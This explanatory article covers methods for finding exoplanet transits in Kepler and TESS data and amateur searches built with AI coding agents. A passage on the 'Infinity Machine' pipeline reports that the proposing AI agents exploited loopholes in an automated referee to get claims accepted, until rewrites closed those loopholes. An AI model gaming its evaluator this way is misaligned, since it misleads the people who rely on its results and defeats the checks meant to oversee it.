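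Folding a light curve 58,400 times takes a lot of computing, but a graphics processor can do many folds at once. DELOS sorts the 40,000 to 70,000 measurements of a star into 4,096 bins and averages each bin. This reduces the noise to 24–32% of its original level, and a transit still fills 3 to 23 bins. In the group's tests, weak transits blurred into the noise with fewer than about 2,000 bins. The program then rescales every folded curve to the same scatter, so scores from quiet and noisy stars are comparable.

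### Learning by comparison

The group trained DELOS using contrastive learning, in which a network learns from the similarities and differences between examples. Computer scientists developed the technique for tasks such as checking signatures and recognising faces.

The training examples began as simulated light curves, each with a planet and random noise. The group based the planets on 60 confirmed ones with periods in the same range. They made two sets of folded curves from each simulation:

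- For the transit set, they folded the light curve at the correct period and moved the dip to 100 different positions.
- For the noise set, they folded the same light curve at 100 wrong periods, so the dips did not line up.

With 100,000 sets of each kind and 100 curves in each set, they had 20 million training curves.

The network turns each curve into a list of numbers. During training, a program adjusts the network so that two transit curves get similar lists, two noise curves get similar lists, and a transit curve and a noise curve get very different ones. It does this by raising the following share for every pair of curves of the same kind:

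share = e^(similarity of the pair / 0.07) / sum of e^(similarity / 0.07) over all other curves

The sum compares the first curve of the pair with every other curve in the batch. If the only others are a transit curve with a similarity of 0.9 and a noise curve with a similarity of 0.8, the share is 81%. If training lowers the noise curve's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the share rises to 99.7%. Dividing by 0.07 magnifies small differences in similarity, so training concentrates on the noise curves that most resemble transits.

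A small classifier then converts the network's output into the final score. DELOS correctly classified 99.3% of the simulated curves in a validation set. The group warn that the score is useful for ranking signals but is not the probability that a signal is a planet.

### How well DELOS works

The group compared DELOS with box least squares and with transit least squares, a similar search that replaces the box with a realistic transit shape. On simulated light curves with signal-to-noise ratios of 6 to 8, DELOS scored 15.5% higher than box least squares and 11.25% higher than transit least squares on a combined measure of precision and recall. Its advantage was smaller for stronger signals. The test conditions favoured DELOS because the simulated curves contained the same purely random noise as its training examples.

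DELOS was also faster, but mostly because of the hardware:

| Method | Seconds per star, 58,400 periods | Seconds per star, 7,567 periods |
|---|---|---|
| DELOS | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Box least squares | About 12 | 2.3 |
| Transit least squares | About 180 | 51.9 |
| Box least squares on a graphics processor | 0.7 | |
| Transit least squares on a graphics processor | 18.3 | |

On a graphics processor, box least squares is three times as fast as DELOS, although the group say DELOS is better at finding weak signals. DELOS could search 156,000 Kepler stars in about 1.3 to 4.2 days, depending on the number of trial periods.

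In real Kepler data, DELOS recovered all 60 confirmed planets in the test sample, each with a score above 0.90. This shows that the program works on real light curves, but not that it can find planets other searches miss. All 60 were already on Kepler's list, and only one, Kepler-1801c, has a signal-to-noise ratio below 10.

The group then removed all known signals from the light curves of 3,493 stars and searched what was left. DELOS gave high scores to several dozen signals. Two control tests show why the group explicitly does not claim these as planet candidates. The group ran the same search on 3,493 simulated light curves with purely random noise, and on the real light curves with their times shuffled so that no planet's transits would repeat.

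| Score above | Light curves with random noise | Shuffled Kepler light curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 289 | 429 |
| 0.80 | 37 | 189 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 73 |
| 0.95 | | 30 |

The shuffled data contained no repeating transits, yet 73 of its light curves scored above 0.90. Noise could therefore account for all of the several dozen signals. Even with a limit of 0.95, a search of 156,000 stars would produce about 1,300 false alarms.

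A related system had already found new planets on very short orbits. In 2024, Wang, Ge and colleagues used graphics processors and a convolutional network to search Kepler data, and reported five planets that earlier searches had missed: Kepler-158d, Kepler-963c, Kepler-879c, Kepler-1489c and KOI-4978.02. Folding works much better for such planets, because one with a one-day orbit transits more than 1,400 times in Kepler's record. Kepler's own pipeline may have missed the five partly because it could weaken such transits when it removed regular waves from the light curves.

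### Four candidates seen once or twice

Folding helps little if a planet transits only once or twice. Volunteers who inspected light curves by eye found most of the early candidates of this kind, according to *Planet Hunters. VIII. Characterization of 41 Long-Period Exoplanet Candidates* (2015).

In *Exploring Long-period Architectures*, Hansen and Dittmann (2026) trained a convolutional network to recognise single transits. The network examines overlapping windows of 128 measurements, or about 2.6 days, with each window starting one measurement after the previous one. A measurement therefore appears in up to 128 windows. The program flags it if the network classifies more than half of those windows as transits.

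The astronomers built one version of the network that used only the star's brightness and another that also used spacecraft diagnostics, such as pointing errors and the speeds of the reaction wheels. They hoped the diagnostics would help the network recognise dips caused by the telescope. The diagnostics had improved an earlier version in 2024, but this time they made almost no difference. The network ranked a transit above a stretch without one 80% of the time with the diagnostics and 81% without them. Hansen and Dittmann suggest that the new windows, about a quarter as long as the old ones, may be too short to capture the spacecraft's disturbances. Both versions led to the same four candidates.

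Like Shallue and Vanderburg, they searched stars that already had known planets or candidates, 1,605 in all. An earlier automated search supports this choice. *The population of long-period transiting exoplanets* (2016) reported 16 long-period candidates among 39,036 stars. Five of them orbited the 844 stars with known planets, nearly 20 times the rate for the other stars.

The network flagged thousands of dips that did not belong to known planets. The table follows the version that used the diagnostics:

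| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| At least one new dip | 905 |
| No more than 30 new dips | 896 |
| Dip not at a time when many stars dimmed alike | 811 |
| Dip convincing by eye | 17 |
| Few quality warnings in the data around the dip | 5 |
| Dips consistent with the rest of the light curve | 4 |

People inspected the 811 stars by eye and removed 794 of them. Hansen and Dittmann required a single dip to be more than 500 parts per million deep, but relaxed this limit for stars with several matching dips. Around a star the size of the Sun, the limit excludes planets less than about 2.4 times as wide as Earth.

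| Candidate | Transits seen | Period (days) | Radius (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler-1752.02 | 2 | 777.8 | 3.55 |
| Kepler-199.03 | 2 | 505.5 or 1,011 | 2.74 |
| Kepler-1897.02 | 1 | At least 342 | 4.81 |
| Kepler-1811.02 | 1 | At least 544 | 3.25 |

The minimum periods come from gaps in the data that could hide other transits. The minimum for Kepler-1811.02 is uncertain because the table of predicted transits also lists a period of 516 days. Kepler's official search could not have found any of the four because it required three transits.

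The two transits of Kepler-199.03 are 1,011 days apart, but there is a gap in the data halfway between them, so a third transit may have gone unrecorded. The planet should transit on 27 March 2028 if its period is 505.5 days, but not if it is 1,011 days.

Hansen and Dittmann found no sign that the dips came from neighbouring stars, but the four objects are still candidates, and confirming them will be difficult. Their transits last more than ten hours, so a telescope on the ground would usually see only the beginning or the end. The stars are also faint, and Kepler-1752.02 would move its star at only about one metre per second, too little to measure at that brightness. PLATO, a European space telescope, may observe the same part of the sky, but the transits would be close to its detection limit.

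The four systems may contain still more planets. Their known inner planets transit slightly early or late, which suggests another planet's gravity is disturbing them. The new candidates are too far away to explain this if their orbits are circular.

### Correcting for the noise without a neural network

Ivashtenko and Zackay (2025), in *An Independent Search for Small Long-period Planets in Kepler data I*, searched all of Kepler's data for weak signals with periods of 50 to 500 days. They used a matched filter, as the official pipeline did, but also corrected for the fact that Kepler's noise produces strong dips far more often than a normal distribution predicts. For each dip, they calculated:

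correction = −2 × ln(frequency in the real noise / frequency in a normal distribution)

They then added the corrections to the square of the combined signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose a signal consists of three dips, each with a ratio of 5. Their combined ratio is √75, or 8.7, which is above the official limit of 7.1. If the real noise produces such dips 100 times as often as a normal distribution would, the correction subtracts 9.2 from the square of each dip's ratio. The combined ratio falls to √(75 − 27.6), or 6.9, which is below the limit. Twelve dips with a ratio of 2.5 also combine to 8.7, but weak dips are about as common as a normal distribution predicts, so the correction barely lowers their combined ratio.

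For each remaining signal, Ivashtenko and Zackay estimated the probability that a planet caused it. They rearranged the data to see how often noise would give the same result, added artificial transits to see how often a planet would, and accounted for how common such planets are.

With these corrections, they expected about one false alarm in the entire search at a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 7.8. They found about 50 likely planets, which they planned to list in a later paper. Most were already Kepler Objects of Interest that astronomers could not validate because of the risk of false alarms. Reliable probabilities are useful for counting planets even if individual candidates remain uncertain. If 100 candidates each have a 70% chance of being real, about 70 of them are planets.

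The correction makes planets with few transits harder to find, because each of their dips has to be strong. Robnik, Seljak and colleagues (2026) note in *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* that the method detects fewer than 10% of planets with only three transits, even when the signals are strong. This is a serious drawback when searching for planets with one-year orbits.

### Examining each transit separately

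Robnik and colleagues looked for faults that imitate transits, such as the sudden drops in pixel sensitivity that cosmic rays cause. Their program compares every part of a light curve with models of these faults and removes the clearest matches before searching for planets. After the search, it examines each transit of each signal.

For example, the folded light curve of KOI-7894.01, a candidate with a period of 348 days, looks like a planet's transit, and the Robovetter gave the candidate a score of 0.84. But two of its five supposed transits are sudden jumps in brightness, one upward and one downward, which combine into a dip when folded. The other three still meet the Robovetter's minimum of three transits.

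Robnik and colleagues instead measure how much of the signal comes from the suspicious transits. They reject it if removing those transits reduces the square of the signal-to-noise ratio by more than half. If all transits have equal weight, the combined ratio is the sum of their separate ratios divided by the square root of their number. Two invented signals show the effect of the rule:

| Ratios of the five transits | Combined ratio | After removing the first two | Fall in the square | Result |
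|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 77% | Rejected |
| 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 40% | Kept |

DELOS scores only folded light curves, so it could make the same mistake the Robovetter made with KOI-7894.01. The Shanghai group acknowledge that the signals DELOS finds need further checks, including for consistency over time.

Robnik and colleagues also use a consistency test, which checks whether each transit contributes about as much as expected to the whole signal. To measure the effect of their improvements, they added artificial planets about twice as wide as Earth, with periods of 200 to 500 days, to the light curves of 5,000 Kepler stars. With the detection limit set so that 1% of stars would produce a false alarm, removing faults before the search increased the number of planets found by a factor of 70. The test for suspicious transits added 17%, and the consistency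 test added another 52%.

### Why a better search can shorten the list

The group then searched 2,974 stars with known planets or candidates, without giving the program any information about the signal it should find. If a star had several planets or candidates, they tested only the one with the weakest signal. The program found every confirmed planet, and the large majority also passed the additional tests. The group checked several of those that failed and found that their transits came at irregular times, which the consistency test does not allow for.

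The program recovered almost all the unconfirmed candidates with short periods or strong signals, but missed most of those with weak signals and long periods. Robnik and colleagues conclude that a considerable portion of the unconfirmed candidates are probably false alarms.

They also examined 44 candidates in or near the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where a planet could have liquid water on its surface. All were between half and two and a half times as wide as Earth. The program rejected five:

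| Candidate | Period (days) | Signal-to-noise before and after removing faults | Earlier estimate of reliability | New estimate of false alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOI-7894.01 | 348 | 8.1, 5.6 | 89% | 91% |
| KOI-8063.01 | 405 | 8.7, 6.7 | 80% | 47% |
| KOI-8107.01 | 579 | 7.4, 8.2 | 62% | 100% |
| KOI-8242.01 | 332 | 6.0, 6.0 | 54% | 85% |
| KOI-7915.01 | 383 | 7.0, 7.3 | 46% | 89% |

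The evidence is strongest for KOI-7894.01 and KOI-8063.01, whose signals weakened sharply when the program removed faults. The program found no faults in KOI-8107.01 and KOI-8242.01, but the astronomers saw likely ones when they inspected the transits by eye. KOI-7915.01 shows no obvious fault and could still be a planet, but its signal is too weak to distinguish from noise.

A better search can shorten the list of candidates because many candidates near the detection limit are false alarms. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the Kepler team estimated that 37% of candidates are planets and 63% are false alarms. If a new search adds five planets to a list of 100 such candidates and removes 50 false alarms, the list shrinks to 55 candidates, including 42 planets, and its reliability rises from 37% to 76%.

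Astronomers already correct for false alarms when they estimate how common planets are, so a shorter list of candidates does not necessarily mean that planets are rarer. Bryson and colleagues report that the first study to make this correction in full roughly halved the estimated number of small planets on long orbits. The new results matter if that correction was too small. According to the earlier reliability estimates, about three of the five rejected candidates should be real. If none are, the estimated number of planets in the habitable zone would probably fall further, because it depends on so few candidates. Robnik and colleagues left that calculation to future work.

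## Amateur searches with AI coding agents

The RAVEN, ExoMiner and DELOS teams built and trained their own specialised classifiers. In autumn 2026, several amateurs searched the same archives using software written by general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, a post of 24 November 2026, describes two such searches. Kevin Bond, an engineer at the company, searched Kepler data with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that can write programs, run them and act on the results). Ethan Byrd, founder of the email infrastructure startup Primitive, searched mainly TESS data with Astra, one of OpenAI's models.

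Bond's program flagged more than 200 signals in Kepler data, but these were announced six months after the May reports, so they can't explain them. Nobody had confirmed a new planet from either search by 27 November, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026).

### Bond's search of 100,000 Kepler stars

Bond became interested in astronomy through photographing the night sky, according to 日本時事新聞's *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (2026), a Japanese account of the post. He had Codex compare published methods of finding transits, combine them into one program and test whether changes to the code improved the search. One of the program's two AI agents picks out promising signals from the light curves, and the other examines them more closely. Ten of the signals the program flagged came from planets that astronomers had already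 confirmed.

The stars probably came from the Kepler Bonus catalogue. Vishal Gajjar, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, said in OpenAI's post that Bond's work showed how citizen scientists with AI could help explore it. *Kepler Bonus* (2023) provides light curves for background stars, which Kepler's official search had not examined separately. It separates stars whose images overlap by modelling how the telescope spreads each star's light over the pixels. *New Rotation Periods from the Kepler Bonus Background Light Curves* (2025) reports 449,913 high-quality light curves in the catalogue, so Bond's 100,000 stars would be less than a quarter of it.

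Two of the signals stood out:

| | KIC 5689121 | KIC 6691030 |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Cool, about half as wide as the Sun | Fainter |
| Time between dips (days) | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| Size of the possible planet | About 2.4 times as wide as Earth | Smaller than Neptune |
| Most transits possible in four years | About 106 | About 304 |

The Kepler Input Catalog (KIC) has about 13.2 million entries. Kepler observed only a small fraction of them as targets, so a KIC number does not mean that the official search covered the star. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) points out that neither star is on Kepler's list of objects of interest.

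The dip at KIC 5689121 should be easy to detect. A planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth would dim a star half as wide as the Sun by about 0.19%, or 1,900 parts per million, about 20 times as much as Kepler-90i dims its star. Even if the noise during each transit were 1,000 parts per million, 106 transits would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20, well above the threshold of 7.1 in Kepler's official search. That search would very probably have detected this signal in an ordinary target star without AI, so the signal most likely went unreported because nobody had searched that star.

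### What the second search established

Bond contacted the SETI Institute, where an astronomer ran a separate search and found the same two signals. This makes it unlikely that a bug in Bond's program produced them, but it does not show what caused the dips. *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다* (송, 2026) reports an objection from the website Tech Times that both searches used the same Kepler light curves. Both would therefore find the same dips even if the cause was an eclipsing binary or an error that the telescope or the processing had already put into the light curves.

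A hidden eclipsing binary only about 1/260 as bright as KIC 5689121 could produce the 0.19% dip, if each eclipse halved the pair's light.

Many background stars also lie near a much brighter star, whose dips in brightness can leak into their light curves. The modelling used to make the Kepler Bonus light curves reduces this contamination, but someone still has to check the pixels for each candidate.

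Gajjar called the first checks encouraging and said that further observations would reveal more.

### Why recovering ten known planets says little

Bond took the ten known planets as evidence that the program could recognise the right kind of signal, and they do show that it can find some real planets. Estimating its completeness also requires the number of known planets it could have recovered, which news reports of the search do not give. If the stars had 12 known planets within the program's range of periods, it recovered 83% of them, but if they had 100, it recovered only 10%. A random half of Kepler's ordinary target stars would have about 1,400 known planets, and finding ten of those would be a very poor result. Background stars have far fewer known planets, so Bond's program may have done much better than that.

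Anyone with Bond's list of stars could count the known planets by checking it against the NASA Exoplanet Archive. Some stars in the Kepler Bonus light curves have confirmed planets, including Kepler-686b, Kepler-770b and three orbiting Kepler-238.

Even a good result would be imprecise with so few planets. If the program recovered 10 of 12, its true recovery rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 98%. Known planets are also easier to find on average than unknown ones, since an earlier search found them. And if Codex used these planets to decide which changes improved the program, they are not an independent test of it.

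The known planets provide even less evidence about the other 190 or so signals. According to 송, Tech Times noted that OpenAI's post gives no false positive rate for the search. Bond could estimate how many signals are false alarms by running the program on light curves turned upside down or rearranged in time, as the Kepler team did. Neither test would count the eclipsing binaries, which need separate checks.

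### Byrd's search of 19 million stars

Byrd tried several AI models before choosing Astra. He had it review published search methods, write the software and make the first checks of promising signals. He designed two searches, one for planets of any kind and one for planets in the habitable zone. The searches covered about 19 million stars, using data from TESS and other public archives.

The first round produced 49 candidates, which Byrd announced on X on 24 October, a month before OpenAI's post. OpenAI does not say which version of Astra he used, but it was probably not GPT-6.2 Astra, which became available to developers on 17 November, according to 日本時事新聞. Byrd has sent one of the strongest candidates to researchers on the TESS mission and is preparing to send two more.

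That is very few candidates for so many stars. RAVEN's search produced one new candidate for every 1,900 stars and the T16 search one for every 5,200, but Byrd's produced one for every 390,000. His software may have been much stricter, which would be reasonable given how many of T16's candidates may be false. It may also have missed nearly all the planets it could have found, or many of the 19 million stars may have had too little usable data. Tests with artificial transits would help distinguish these explanations. Byrd has promised a paper and a data release, which Faisal says will let other researchers rerun the search.

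### General AI models as authors of search software

According to 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), a Chinese report, the core of both Bond's and Byrd's searches came from methods that astronomers had already published. Unlike AstroNet, which was itself a new method, the AI they used turned those methods into working programs and helped sort the results.

If a language model writes a standard box search correctly, the program will find the same dips as one written by an astronomer. The main new risk is a mistake in the code that the user does not notice. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) measured this risk for AI agents that write tools to analyse X-ray data. Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools, and 47 of them (72%) passed the automatic checks, which included repeated test runs. A second AI model, from a different company, then reviewed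 the code and missed one of the 47. But it rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, so a person who relied on it would have to discard or recheck a lot of good work.

The results do not apply directly to planet searches, but they suggest that a program may run without errors and still be wrong. The risk is smaller when someone else has found the same signal with separate software, which is the main value of the SETI Institute's search.

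Bond's program also uses agents to judge signals, much as a person would by eye. Unlike a person, an agent can examine thousands of artificial transits and false signals without getting tired, so researchers can measure how often the agents are wrong.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports some measurements of this kind. In this system, AI agents propose discoveries and an automated referee accepts or rejects them. The developers used it to search TESS light curves of about 17,000 stars, at a cost of about $58. They tested the final referee on known planets and candidates as well as on invented claims:

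| Test | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Candidates and planets on the TESS mission's list | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Known planets in full-frame images | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Random fake claims | 0 of 80 |

These figures include the denominators that reports of Bond's search omit. They still don't cover the first stage, in which agents propose planets, so they don't count planets the agents missed. Random fakes are also easier to reject than eclipsing binaries.

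The referee needed four rewrites before it reached this standard. Two rewrites closed loopholes that the proposing agents had exploited to get their claims accepted. Another followed a manual inspection that found blends, eclipsing binaries and signals at the wrong period. The last fixed a bug that the human operator had found. A separate AI reviewer caught a 1,000-day error in the time of a transit.

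One candidate survived, around the small star G 249-11, about 95 light-years away. If it is a planet, it would be 1.6 times as wide as Earth and orbit its star every 5.3 days. The developers used two sectors of data to predict when dips in the star's brightness would occur in two later sectors, then compared the result with 400 control runs. They estimated about a 0.2% chance that noise would match the predictions equally well. They still call it a candidate because they have not ruled out an eclipsing companion or a faint neighbouring star.

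Other projects have found no planet candidates so far. Wanderers, a volunteer project that plans to have people's AI agents check TESS signals, finished a pilot search of 1,998 stars in November 2026. It ruled out all 23 strong repeating signals, and none of the 301 single dips passed its checks. At RAVEN's rate, searching that many stars would yield only about one new candidate, so finding none is unsurprising.

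### The checks that remain

OpenAI says confirming a planet could take months or years. The signals from Bond's and Byrd's searches still need the usual checks: tests for eclipsing binaries, pixel data and high-resolution images to show which star dims, a calculation of the false positive probability, observations of further transits, and a mass measurement if the star is bright enough.

Predicting a transit requires a much more precise orbital period than the news reports give. Kepler stopped observing its original field in 2013, and a planet with a 13.8-day orbit would have completed about 357 orbits since then. If the period is off by 0.05 days, as rounding to 13.8 allows, the prediction is now wrong by almost 18 days, which is longer than one orbit. With a period accurate to ten seconds, the error would be about an hour.

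Another amateur, Pavel Rabtsevich, has already arranged such a test. *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* (Wright, 2026) describes how Rabtsevich, a product manager in Spain, searched TESS data on more than 126,000 stars using several AI tools, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. He found that the star TIC 4206066 dims every 3.18 days, possibly because of a planet about 1.4 times as wide as Earth. The same dimming appears in TESS data from 2018 and 2020.

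At Rabtsevich's request, the TESS team scheduled observations of the star every two minutes from 31 October to 26 November, enough time for about eight transits. He published the expected transit times beforehand, so nobody could adjust the prediction to fit the result. If the dips occurred at those times, random noise would be a very unlikely explanation, but an eclipsing binary would produce equally regular dips.

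It would be difficult to measure the mass of a planet around KIC 5689121. If the planet has six times Earth's mass and the star has half the Sun's, the star moves back and forth at only about 2.5 metres per second. The planet that Roth and colleagues confirmed moves its star about thirty times as fast.

Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, a NASA Exoplanet Science Institute scientist who worked on the K2 catalogue behind NASA's 172 candidates, told Wright that there are already too many candidates for the available telescopes to follow up, and that some stars are too faint to follow up at all. Hardegree-Ullman expects people to keep using AI tools to combine public code for searches and basic vetting, but doubts that the tools will help much with confirming planets.
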